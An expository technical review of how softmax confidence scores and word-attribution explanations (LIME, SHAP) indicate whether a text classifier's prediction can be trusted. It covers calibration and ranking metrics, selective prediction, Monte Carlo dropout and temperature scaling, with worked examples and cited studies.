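# Classifier confidence and explanations as signs that a prediction can be trusted

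## What a confidence score and an explanation each say about a prediction

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "legitimate". Developers train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled, then measure its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on texts they held back from training. Accuracy describes how the classifier does across all of those texts, but someone deciding whether to delete a particular email needs reason to believe that the label on that email is correct.

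Most classifiers supply a confidence score with each label. Separate software can add an explanation, usually a list of the words that pushed the model towards its answer. The score is a single number and needs no extra computation. The explanation gives more detail but takes hundreds or thousands of further runs of the model to produce, which is worthwhile only if the added detail is useful.

### From logits to a confidence score

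Before it chooses a label, a neural classifier computes one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages into complaint, question and praise, and produces the logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for one message. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 9.41. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The classifier picks "complaint", and the largest of the three values, 0.79, is its softmax confidence. Papers also call this number MaxProb or maximum softmax probability, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made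 it the baseline for spotting errors.

The softmax formula does not take into account whether the prediction is correct. It spreads a total of 1 over the listed classes whatever the text is, so even a message in a language absent from the training data gets a predicted class and a percentage. The exponential also makes the confidence sensitive to the size of the logits. Doubling all three in the example, to 4.0, 1.0 and −2.0, leaves the classes in the same order but raises the confidence from 0.79 to 0.95. Only a check against labelled texts can show which figure is better.

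### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be checked for calibration and for ranking, and it can pass one check while failing the other. A score is calibrated if, among predictions with the same confidence, the share that are correct equals that confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Ranking concerns only whether correct predictions get higher scores than wrong ones.

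Two invented classifiers, Flat and Split, show that confidence scores can be calibrated without ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, and vice versa. Both classify 80 of 100 texts correctly. Flat gives every prediction a score of 0.8, which matches its accuracy, so it is calibrated, but identical scores can't separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones. Split gives 0.99 to each of its 80 correct predictions and 0.97 to each of its 20 wrong ones. This ranks the predictions perfectly, but Split is poorly calibrated because every prediction it scores at 0.97 is wrong.

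Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the calibration half. It sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with the bins' sizes as weights:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All of Flat's predictions fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so its ECE is 0. With ten bins, all of Split's predictions also share one bin, where average confidence is 0.986 and accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE is 0.186. With a hundred bins, the 0.97s and 0.99s would fall into separate bins and Split's ECE would be 0.202, so an ECE means little without the number of bins.

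For ranking the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. Ties earn half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, which gives

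$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two scores. Every draw from Flat is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for guessing. Split scores 1.

People use a ranking to decide which outputs to accept. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier plus a score and a threshold. It answers when the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. With a threshold of 0.98, Split answers 80% of the texts with no errors. With Flat, any threshold up to 0.8 accepts every text and any higher one accepts none. For a classifier of accuracy $a$, the best possible score gives perfect accuracy up to coverage $a$ and accuracy $a/c$ at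 a higher coverage $c$. At 90% coverage, this limit is 89% accuracy for both classifiers, and Split reaches it.

| | Flat | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right / wrong | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Accuracy on all texts | 80% | 80% |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.186 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage available without errors | none | 80% |

Split's fault is much easier to repair than Flat's. A lookup table that replaces 0.99 with 1 and 0.97 with 0 brings Split's ECE to zero. No table can help Flat, because it would only replace one constant score with another. Recalibration in practice works similarly. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, which developers fit on held-out data, and Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. But with two classes it leaves the order of predictions unchanged, and with three or more it may swap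 only a few. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such rescaling has limited value for deciding when to abstain, and that better abstention needs a score that reorders the predictions.

A low ECE can therefore make a single prediction seem more trustworthy than it is. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Flat's case, an ECE of zero with an AUROC of 0.5, as a reason to report both measures. *Beyond ECE* (2026) also warns that one or a few very confident mistakes barely change the average in a large test set, however harmful each one is.

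### How LIME assigns numbers to words

The explanations at issue here are mostly word attributions, which give each word a number for its contribution to the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the most widely used methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It never looks inside the classifier. It alters the text many times and watches the output. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does:

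1. It picks a random number of the text's distinct words and deletes them, along with all their repetitions. By default it makes 5,000 such shortened texts.
2. It runs the classifier on each shortened text and records the probability of the class under study.
3. It gives each shortened text a weight according to how much of the original survives. With the default setting, a text that lost a quarter of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.87, one that lost half gets 0.50, and one that lost three quarters gets 0.14.
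4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. The coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a shortened version, and $z'$ is a list with a one for each word kept and a zero for each word deleted. The classifier's probability is $f(z)$, the weight from step 3 is $\pi_x(z)$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a complexity penalty, which in the original method limits the number of words in the explanation. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of word $i$.

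If "refund" receives +0.25 in the customer message, then the shortened texts that kept "refund" had a "complaint" probability about 0.25 higher than those that lost it, other words being equal. A negative number marks evidence against the class. LIME is therefore breaking down the softmax probability, the same 0.79 used as the confidence score. It never uses the true label, so it explains a wrong prediction as readily as a right one.

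*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which also credits each word with a share of the output. A word's share is the average change in the output when that word is added to the text, taken over every order in which the words could be added, so the shares add up exactly to the difference between this output and the model's average output. The version of SHAP that fits a linear model, as LIME does, gives high weight to texts with nearly all or nearly none of their words left, whereas LIME gives very little weight to texts with few words left.

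Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and neither method guarantees it for a neural network. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives large coefficients to the words that matter when the classifier is linear or a small decision tree. They also found that changing the width of the weighting in step 3 can reverse an attribution. In one experiment, the word "came" counted against the class at a narrow setting and for it at a wider one, and they know of no principled way to choose the setting. A sum of separate contributions also cannot express that "good" supports a positive label on its own but counts against it after "not". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the classifier's behaviour is that uneven, and suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits the shortened texts.

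### Correct, and correct for sound reasons

"Trustworthy" can mean that the label is correct, or that it is correct for sound reasons, meaning that the prediction rests on parts of the text that bear on the label. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of correct labelling without sound reasons. They trained a support vector machine classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism group.

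A rule that looked for that one word and predicted "atheism" with a confidence of 0.99 would be accurate and perfectly calibrated on those posts, but its reason would have nothing to do with religion. Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it occurs with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The accuracy test was unlikely to reveal this shortcut because the held-out posts came from the same collection as the training posts. One explanation was enough to make the problem apparent. It is harder to establish whether people can rely on attributions for this in general, and the trust experiments in the same paper only began to test it.

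A classifier can also rely on a relevant word and still be wrong. For example, it might label the sarcastic review "Wonderful, it broke on the first day" as positive because of the word "Wonderful", which does bear on sentiment.

How much unsound reasons matter depends on which texts the classifier will be used on. The word "Posting" would still help sort the rest of the same newsgroup archive. Under domain shift, when the texts in use differ from the training texts, the cue may disappear or become associated with the other class, and a confidence figure measured on the old texts no longer applies to the new ones.

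### A test for added information

Comparing two error detectors can show whether an explanation adds information about correctness. An error detector is a second model or rule that predicts whether a classifier's answer is wrong. One detector receives only the confidence score, the other receives the score and the explanation, and both run on the same examples. If the detector with the explanation has a higher AUROC, or higher accuracy at equal coverage, the explanation contained information about correctness that the score lacked. The explanation could not improve the results on Split, because the score already ranks perfectly there. Flat leaves the most room for an explanation to improve on the score.

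The comparison needs some care, because software that processes explanations usually takes in other facts about the text on the way. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, handled this with an intermediate detector. Their simplest baseline applied a threshold to MaxProb. The intermediate one, BowProp, received the model's probabilities along with plain properties of the text, such as its parts of speech. The full version received all of that plus attributions from LIME or SHAP. A gain over MaxProb alone might come from something as cheap as the length of the passage, while a gain over BowProp has to come from the attributions. (They call the detector a "calibrator", though its job is to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is ranking in the sense above.)

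There is a ceiling on what any such test can find. The software computes an explanation from the model and the text, and makes no new observation of the world. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this into a proposition. Let $R$ be the expected performance of an ideal decision-maker, one who knows exactly how texts and predictions go together with the truth. With $X$ for the text, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation,

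$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The explanation adds nothing for this agent, who could have worked it out unaided. Real readers and error detectors are much less capable. A detector that receives only a confidence score of 0.79 has almost no information about the message or how the model handled it, and an explanation can supply some of what is missing.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, but the group may consist of one half in which everyone has it and another in which 20% do. The error from giving both halves the same score is called grouping loss. It measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases that share a score. For squared error, it is the variance of those probabilities, here $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Recalibration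 cannot remove this error because it gives both halves the same new score.

They looked for hidden subgroups in the predictions of BART, a language model that judged whether a topic label fitted a question from the Yahoo Answers website. They had tuned the model on five topics and tested it on those and five others. They used the network's internal representation of the text to split questions with similar scores into two parts, then compared the share of true labels in each. The shares differed on the unfamiliar topics, even after recalibration, but they found no evidence of a difference on the familiar ones. Their method gives only a lower bound, so it may have missed finer subgroups. Still, the result suggests that an explanation is most likely to add information when the texts differ from the training data.

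An attribution list alone does not show which subgroup a prediction belongs to. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, imagine an alien who knows no human language and sees that the word "basketball" led a model to predict "sports". The alien learns something about the model but still cannot tell whether the prediction is right. They prove more generally that, once a person has seen the predicted label, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the model's errors unless they know something about the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise concludes that a person can check a recommendation, with or without an explanation, only if they know enough to recognise a good answer.

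So the explanation has to be compared with something, such as a person's own knowledge or the vocabulary that normally appears in a class. For example, a "sports" prediction based on "basketball" fits the usual vocabulary, but one based on "Re" does not. Another option is a record of past errors, which Ye and Durrett gave their detector as 500 labelled examples from the new domain.

These standards can conflict. Chen and colleagues discuss a classifier of deceptive hotel reviews that treats "Chicago" as a sign of deception. Most readers would think a city's name is irrelevant and suspect an error. In that dataset, however, paid writers had invented the fake reviews, all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood, so the word did carry information. One remedy Chen and colleagues propose is to print a measured accuracy next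 to the explanation, for instance that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" weighs heavily.

A detector trained on errors from the newsgroup collection would learn that predictions based on the word "Posting" are nearly always correct, so it would give them high scores and accept them. Those scores would be accurate for posts in that collection, but a person who saw from the explanation that the predictions relied on this word would still have good reason not to use the classifier anywhere else.

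## How well softmax confidence separates right from wrong answers on text

Someone who knows how harmful a mistake would be can set a confidence threshold for acting on a prediction, which a list of influential words doesn't allow. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described this rule for pattern recognition systems in general, before neural text classifiers existed. The rule's derivation also shows what properties a score must have before people can rely on it.

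### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 10, an abstention costs 1 because a person then reads the text, and a correct label costs nothing. If the predicted class has a probability $p$ of being the true one, the expected cost of answering is $10(1-p)$. Abstaining always costs 1. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as abstaining when

$$10(1-p) \le 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 0.9$$

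At a probability of 0.95, answering costs 0.5 on average, half the price of abstaining. At 0.80 it costs 2, twice the price.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) writes $C_c$, $C_r$ and $C_e$ for the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and an error, and assumes $C_c < C_r < C_e$. In that notation the threshold is

$$p \ge \frac{C_e - C_r}{C_e - C_c}$$

With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so answering in the example costs at most 5 on average. If a human reader costs 6 per text, the classifier should answer every text.

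Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An inaccurate score therefore does harm only when it puts a text on the wrong side of the threshold, but that harm can be large. If a classifier gives a score of 0.95 to texts of which it labels only 80% correctly, a user following the rule will answer, with an average loss of 2 per answer, compared with 1 for abstaining.

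*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, a classifier that is overconfident only when it predicts "complaint" needs a higher threshold for complaints than for praise.

Someone who sees only the score doesn't need the true probability that each prediction is right, as long as the score is calibrated. Among texts with a calibrated score of 0.9, nine in ten predictions are right, and answering costs an average of 1 per text. But grouping loss still costs money. Suppose the classifier is always right on half of those texts and right 80% of the time on the other half. Answering only the first half and abstaining on the rest would lower the average cost from 1 to 0.5, but this isn't possible using the score alone because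 both halves have the same score.

If a score is badly calibrated but ranks predictions well, like Split's, developers can try several thresholds on labelled texts and keep the one that works best.

### The 2016 baseline on text

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the ranking on images, speech and text. Their text models were small by current standards. For IMDB film reviews, they represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, averaged these lists over the review, and fed the result to a linear classifier. They used 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. They did much the same for newsgroup posts. For Reuters news stories, they used a one-layer network that ignored word order. They also tested part-of-speech tagging, where the classifier labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, using a recurrent network for Wall Street Journal text and a two-layer network for tweets.

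| Dataset | Classes | Test error | AUROC for telling right from wrong | Mean confidence of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts | 15 | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Reuters, smaller set | 6 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Reuters, larger set | 40 | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Wall Street Journal tagging | 45 | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Tweet tagging | 25 | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

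The AUROC was lowest on IMDB, at 0.82, and all six values were far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is a strong result for a score that the classifier already computes with every prediction.

Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless call the score misleading when viewed in isolation, because of the figures in the last column. The wrong IMDB predictions had an average confidence of 74%, which a reader would probably take to mean a fairly safe answer. In the smaller Reuters set, the average for wrong predictions was 77%, although with six classes the confidence could have been as low as 17%.

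These averages do not prove that the classifiers were overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 26 errors per 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.74. According to a bound in *Beyond ECE*, the average confidence of a calibrated classifier's wrong predictions cannot exceed its overall accuracy. All six rows of the table satisfy that bound. On IMDB, for example, the average confidence of wrong predictions is 0.74 and the accuracy is 0.88. The column does show how confident an error looks to a person who sees only that prediction. The score becomes informative when that person can compare it with the scores of other predictions.

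When errors are rare, AUROC also overstates how easy they are to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and the area averages it as the search widens from the least confident predictions to the rest. It was 0.35 on the smaller Reuters set, against 0.025 for flagging at random, and 0.36 on IMDB, against 0.12. Checking low-confidence predictions therefore finds errors much more often than checking random ones, but on average about two in three of the flagged predictions were correct.

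These figures measure only correctness. The newsgroup posts come from the same collection in which LIME exposed the shortcut "Posting". The table would count a correct label as a success even if the classifier based it on a message header.

Hendrycks and Gimpel published the figures as a baseline for other methods to improve on. They also described their own method, which adds a network trained to reconstruct the input. It did better than the softmax score on some tasks and worse on others.

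### Softmax confidence against Monte Carlo dropout

The best-known alternative to softmax confidence is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and processes the same text many times, with a different random part switched off each time. The confidence is the average of the softmax outputs, or a measure of how closely the runs agree.

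Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, asked whether the extra runs that dropout requires are worth the added computation. They used five datasets: 20 Newsgroups, Amazon reviews of sports goods rated one to five stars, IMDb reviews, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), and Wikipedia sentences labelled by whether they need a citation. For each dataset they trained two convolutional networks. One used GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way wherever it occurs, and the other used the output of BERT, a pretrained language model that represents each word in its context. To reduce the computation for dropout, they repeated only the last part of the network, 50 times per text.

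Even this faster version took at least ten times as long as softmax. On the 20 Newsgroups test set, the runs took 1.09 seconds, compared with 0.013 for softmax, and on the much larger Amazon set they took 4.9 seconds, compared with 0.41. One way to combine the runs is to count how many predict each class and compute the entropy of the counts, which is low when the runs agree. That step added 12 seconds on 20 Newsgroups and 216 seconds on IMDb.

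To measure quality, Holm and colleagues removed the least certain texts and scored the rest by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. The results on 20 Newsgroups with BERT were:

| Share of texts removed | Softmax | Dropout, average of runs | Dropout, entropy of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.905 |
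| 20% | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| 30% | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.958 |
| 40% | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.970 |

The plain softmax score did best here once any texts were removed. With GloVe vectors, the entropy method led by only about 0.001. One of these two methods came first in most of the other comparisons, and the difference between them was small.

In the same table, about one prediction in seven was wrong before any texts were removed, so with a perfect ranking, removing about 14% of the texts would have eliminated every error. With the softmax score, confident errors still remained after 40% of the texts were removed.

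The two approaches were also close on calibration, with ECE values within 0.01 of each other on every dataset. They differed more when Holm and colleagues added random noise to the BERT representations of the newsgroup posts. Accuracy fell, but softmax stayed highly confident, while dropout's confidence adjusted better. Holm and colleagues recommend softmax when the classifier is accurate and computing time is scarce, and a method that uses more computation for critical uses such as health care. They acknowledge that their low-compute version of dropout may understate what the full version can do.

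In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) found dropout worse than softmax at signalling errors. They trained an LSTM (a recurrent network), two sizes of BERT, and ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT, on three tasks about pairs of sentences. In one of these tasks, MNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They measured dropout uncertainty as the variance across ten runs per text, and softmax gave the better trade-off between errors and coverage in 15 of 16 comparisons. In further tests with BERT, dropout needed at least 20 runs to match softmax.

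But Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, favoured dropout. They used 30 runs, tuned every method beforehand, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They estimate that dropout beats the softmax score in 62% to 85% of trials. The number of runs probably explains much of the disagreement with Xin and colleagues, who also found that dropout catches up as the runs increase. However, a win rate doesn't show how many errors a user would avoid by using 30 times the computation. Scores also varied considerably between seeds, which is a reason to distrust comparisons based on a single trained model.

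### Do stronger models rank their predictions better?

Xin and colleagues concluded that stronger models are both more accurate and better at estimating confidence. They counted the pairs in which a wrong prediction had higher confidence than a right one, and divided by the square of the number of texts. On MNLI, the result was 6.8% for the LSTM, 2.55% for the smaller BERT and 2.45% for the larger BERT.

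Gu and Hopkins noticed that the share of misordered pairs falls as accuracy rises, even if the ranking is no better, because a classifier with few errors has few right–wrong pairs to misorder. They instead divide the number of misordered pairs by the number of right–wrong pairs and subtract the result from 1. Apart from ties, this gives the AUROC.

Applying the correction to the published MNLI figures changes part of the conclusion. With accuracy $a$ and reversed share $r$,

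$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx 1 - \frac{r}{a(1-a)}$$

which gives about 0.70 for the LSTM, 0.80 for the smaller BERT and 0.79 for the larger. On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, the values are about 0.62, 0.85 and 0.86. The step from the LSTM to a pretrained model made confidence a much better guide to errors. The step from the smaller BERT to the larger reduced the number of errors but left the ranking about where it was.

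### Other methods across 17 datasets

Dropout is one of several methods that might improve on the softmax score. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared dropout with three other methods on 17 datasets, using BERT. The tasks were inference between sentences (as in MNLI), detection of duplicate questions or sentences, and question answering. They measured performance by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the answered texts against the share of texts answered. This area amounts to an average error rate over all thresholds, so lower is better.

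No method consistently and considerably beat MaxProb. On the inference datasets, dropout improved the area by an average of 0.28 points on texts like the training data, but only 0.08 on texts from other sources. On adversarial texts, which researchers design to make models fail, every method did worse than MaxProb. Dropout did 1.76 points worse on adversarial duplicate detection. Varshney and colleagues explain that the separate dropout runs are mostly wrong on such texts, so combining them makes the estimate worse.

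They also trained error detectors on held-out examples. Two were random forests that received the length of the text, the softmax probabilities and, on the classification tasks, the predicted label. The forests brought a small improvement in most cases, and the largest was on DNLI, an inference dataset. There the classifier was right 94% of the time when it predicted "entailment" and 91% when it predicted "contradiction", but only 76% when it predicted "neutral", so the detectors could learn to discount neutral predictions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* recommends a separate threshold for each class in this situation, which requires only a record of errors by predicted label and no explanation method.

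The remaining detector was a second BERT model that read the whole text and predicted whether the first model had answered correctly. Although it had more information than any other detector, it did worse than MaxProb in nearly every case. Varshney and colleagues suspect that the texts a model gets wrong look much like the ones it gets right, so a detector can learn little from the words alone. To do better, a detector that uses explanations must reduce its input to a few properties that differ between right and wrong answers.

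Changing how the classifier is trained has not produced a clearly better method either. Xin and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever a wrong prediction had higher confidence than a right one in the same batch. This reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by about 10%. Gu and Hopkins found the penalty promising, but it did not reliably beat ordinary softmax confidence with batches of 8 or 16 texts. They thought it would need batches of at least 32.

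In these comparisons, MaxProb is a hard baseline to beat on texts like the training data. Methods that need much more computation may do slightly better, depending on the task and on how much computation the developers can use.

### What temperature scaling changes

Confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones may still be inaccurate as probabilities. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation for why modern networks tend to set them too high. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, the sum of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. Once the network labels nearly all the training examples correctly, the only way to reduce this sum further is to push $p$ closer to 1, so training keeps raising the confidence.

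Temperature scaling corrects this after training. If $T$, the temperature, is the number that divides the logits, the new confidence is

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled texts, which takes a fraction of a second. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. For the customer message with logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, a temperature of 2 reduces the confidence from 0.79 to 0.59.

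With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z_1 - z_2|/T}}$$

A larger gap gives a higher confidence at any temperature, so temperature scaling changes neither the order of the predictions nor the AUROC. Three texts with gaps of 1, 2 and 4 have confidences of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98 at a temperature of 1, and 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88 at a temperature of 2. A user who answers the most confident third of the texts answers the same text at both temperatures, but a user who applies Chow's threshold of 0.9 answers one text before scaling and none after it.

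Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of texts by confidence only when there are two classes, although Xin and colleagues write that it does so in general. Suppose one text has the logits 12, 10 and 0, and another has 3, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91 at a temperature of 1, but 0.73 and 0.69 at a temperature of 2, so the order reverses. This happens because the first text has one close competitor and the second has two distant ones, and a higher temperature raises the probabilities of distant competitors proportionally more.

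Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE), measured with 15 bins, on three of four text datasets. ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1% on 20 Newsgroups, from 6.6% to 1.8% on film-review sentences sorted into two classes, and from 6.7% to 2.6% on film-review sentences sorted into five. On the Reuters stories it rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%, because there was almost no error to correct.

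Newer models still need such a correction. Estienne et al. (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, found that fine-tuning large language models on small amounts of data greatly improves their decisions, but overfitting harms their class probabilities. Combining fine-tuning with a calibration step improved both.

### Why accurate classifiers look well calibrated

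The tiny ECE on Reuters has a less flattering explanation than good calibration. Suppose a classifier is overconfident in every bin. Its ECE is then simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, and because confidence cannot exceed 1,

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

If a classifier assigns 100% confidence to every prediction, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, so its ECE is only 0.03 at 97% accuracy but 0.20 at 80%. Guo and colleagues made a similar observation about Reuters, where the classifier's error rate was 2.97% and the ratio of its ECE to its error rate was comparable to that on other datasets.

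Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*. They fine-tuned small and large language models to classify text and compared them with logistic regression, an older linear method that usually gives well-calibrated probabilities. The language models classified better but were still markedly overconfident, even though their ECE and Brier scores sometimes made them look better calibrated than logistic regression.

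The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that this measure penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right from wrong answers. But the measure is an average over all predictions, so it stays low when a large majority of them are correct.

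A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a hypothetical classifier labels 1,000 texts, gets 970 right and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.98. All the predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is $|0.97 - 0.98| = 0.01$, which most people would call excellent. The Brier score is 0.029. Yet the 30 wrong predictions have the same confidence as the 970 right ones.

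The low ECE accurately describes the whole set. With an error cost of 10 and an abstention cost of 1, answering all 1,000 texts costs 300 and abstaining on all of them costs 1,000, so the user is right to answer. But small gaps between confidence and accuracy matter when the error cost is high. If an error costs 40, Chow's threshold is 0.975. The user answers because the confidence score of 0.98 is above the threshold, but the true accuracy is only 0.97, so answering costs 1,200 when abstaining would have cost 1,000.

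Fonseca and colleagues propose the Balanced Brier Score to make the errors visible. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and balances the contributions of correct and wrong predictions within each bin, so the larger group no longer dominates the score. By this measure, the small and large language models were substantially worse calibrated than ECE and the ordinary Brier score had indicated.

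The simplest way to balance correct and wrong predictions is to give the two groups equal weight in each bin. For the invented classifier, the squared error is 0.0004 on a correct prediction and 0.9604 on a wrong one, so equal weighting raises the mean from 0.029 to 0.48. The next table compares this classifier with two others that also get 970 of 1,000 texts right. The last row is the Calibrated Size Ratio from *Beyond ECE*.

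| | Always 0.97 | Always 0.98 | 0.99 when right, 0.60 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Brier score | 0.0291 | 0.0292 | 0.0109 |
| Squared error, equal weights | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calibrated Size Ratio | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.08 |

Only the third classifier's scores would let a user find the errors, yet it ranks last on ECE. With equal weighting, it ranks first by a wide margin.

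Equal weighting also has a drawback, as the first column shows. A classifier that gives every text a score of 0.97 and is right 97% of the time is calibrated by definition, but its balanced figure is nearly as bad as the overconfident classifier's. Among constant scores, 0.5 does best under equal weights, whatever the accuracy. The balanced figure mostly measures how confident a classifier is when it is wrong, which is useful but differs from calibration as Guo and colleagues define it. The calibration curves that Fonseca and colleagues also examined are therefore important support for the claim that fine-tuned language models are overconfident. These curves plot accuracy against confidence directly, and they also indicated overconfidence.

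The Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) gives errors more weight without penalising a calibrated classifier. It adds up the errors, each weighted by how surprising it is at its stated confidence:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

A calibrated classifier has an expected score of 1. An error at 0.98 confidence has a weight of 50, so the invented classifier's 30 errors give $30 \times 50 / 1000 = 1.5$. A calibrated classifier with the same confidence would need 1,500 texts to make 30 errors.

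*Beyond ECE* also gives a test of whether such an excess could be due to chance. With 1,000 texts, a ratio of 1.5 is about 2.3 standard deviations above 1, which is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. With 100 texts and three errors, the same ratio is only 0.7 standard deviations above 1, so the excess could easily be luck. ECE is 0.01 in both cases. The test is less exact on small samples. On synthetic, perfectly calibrated data with 100 cases, the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 in 0.7% of runs, while the normal distribution predicts 0.13%.

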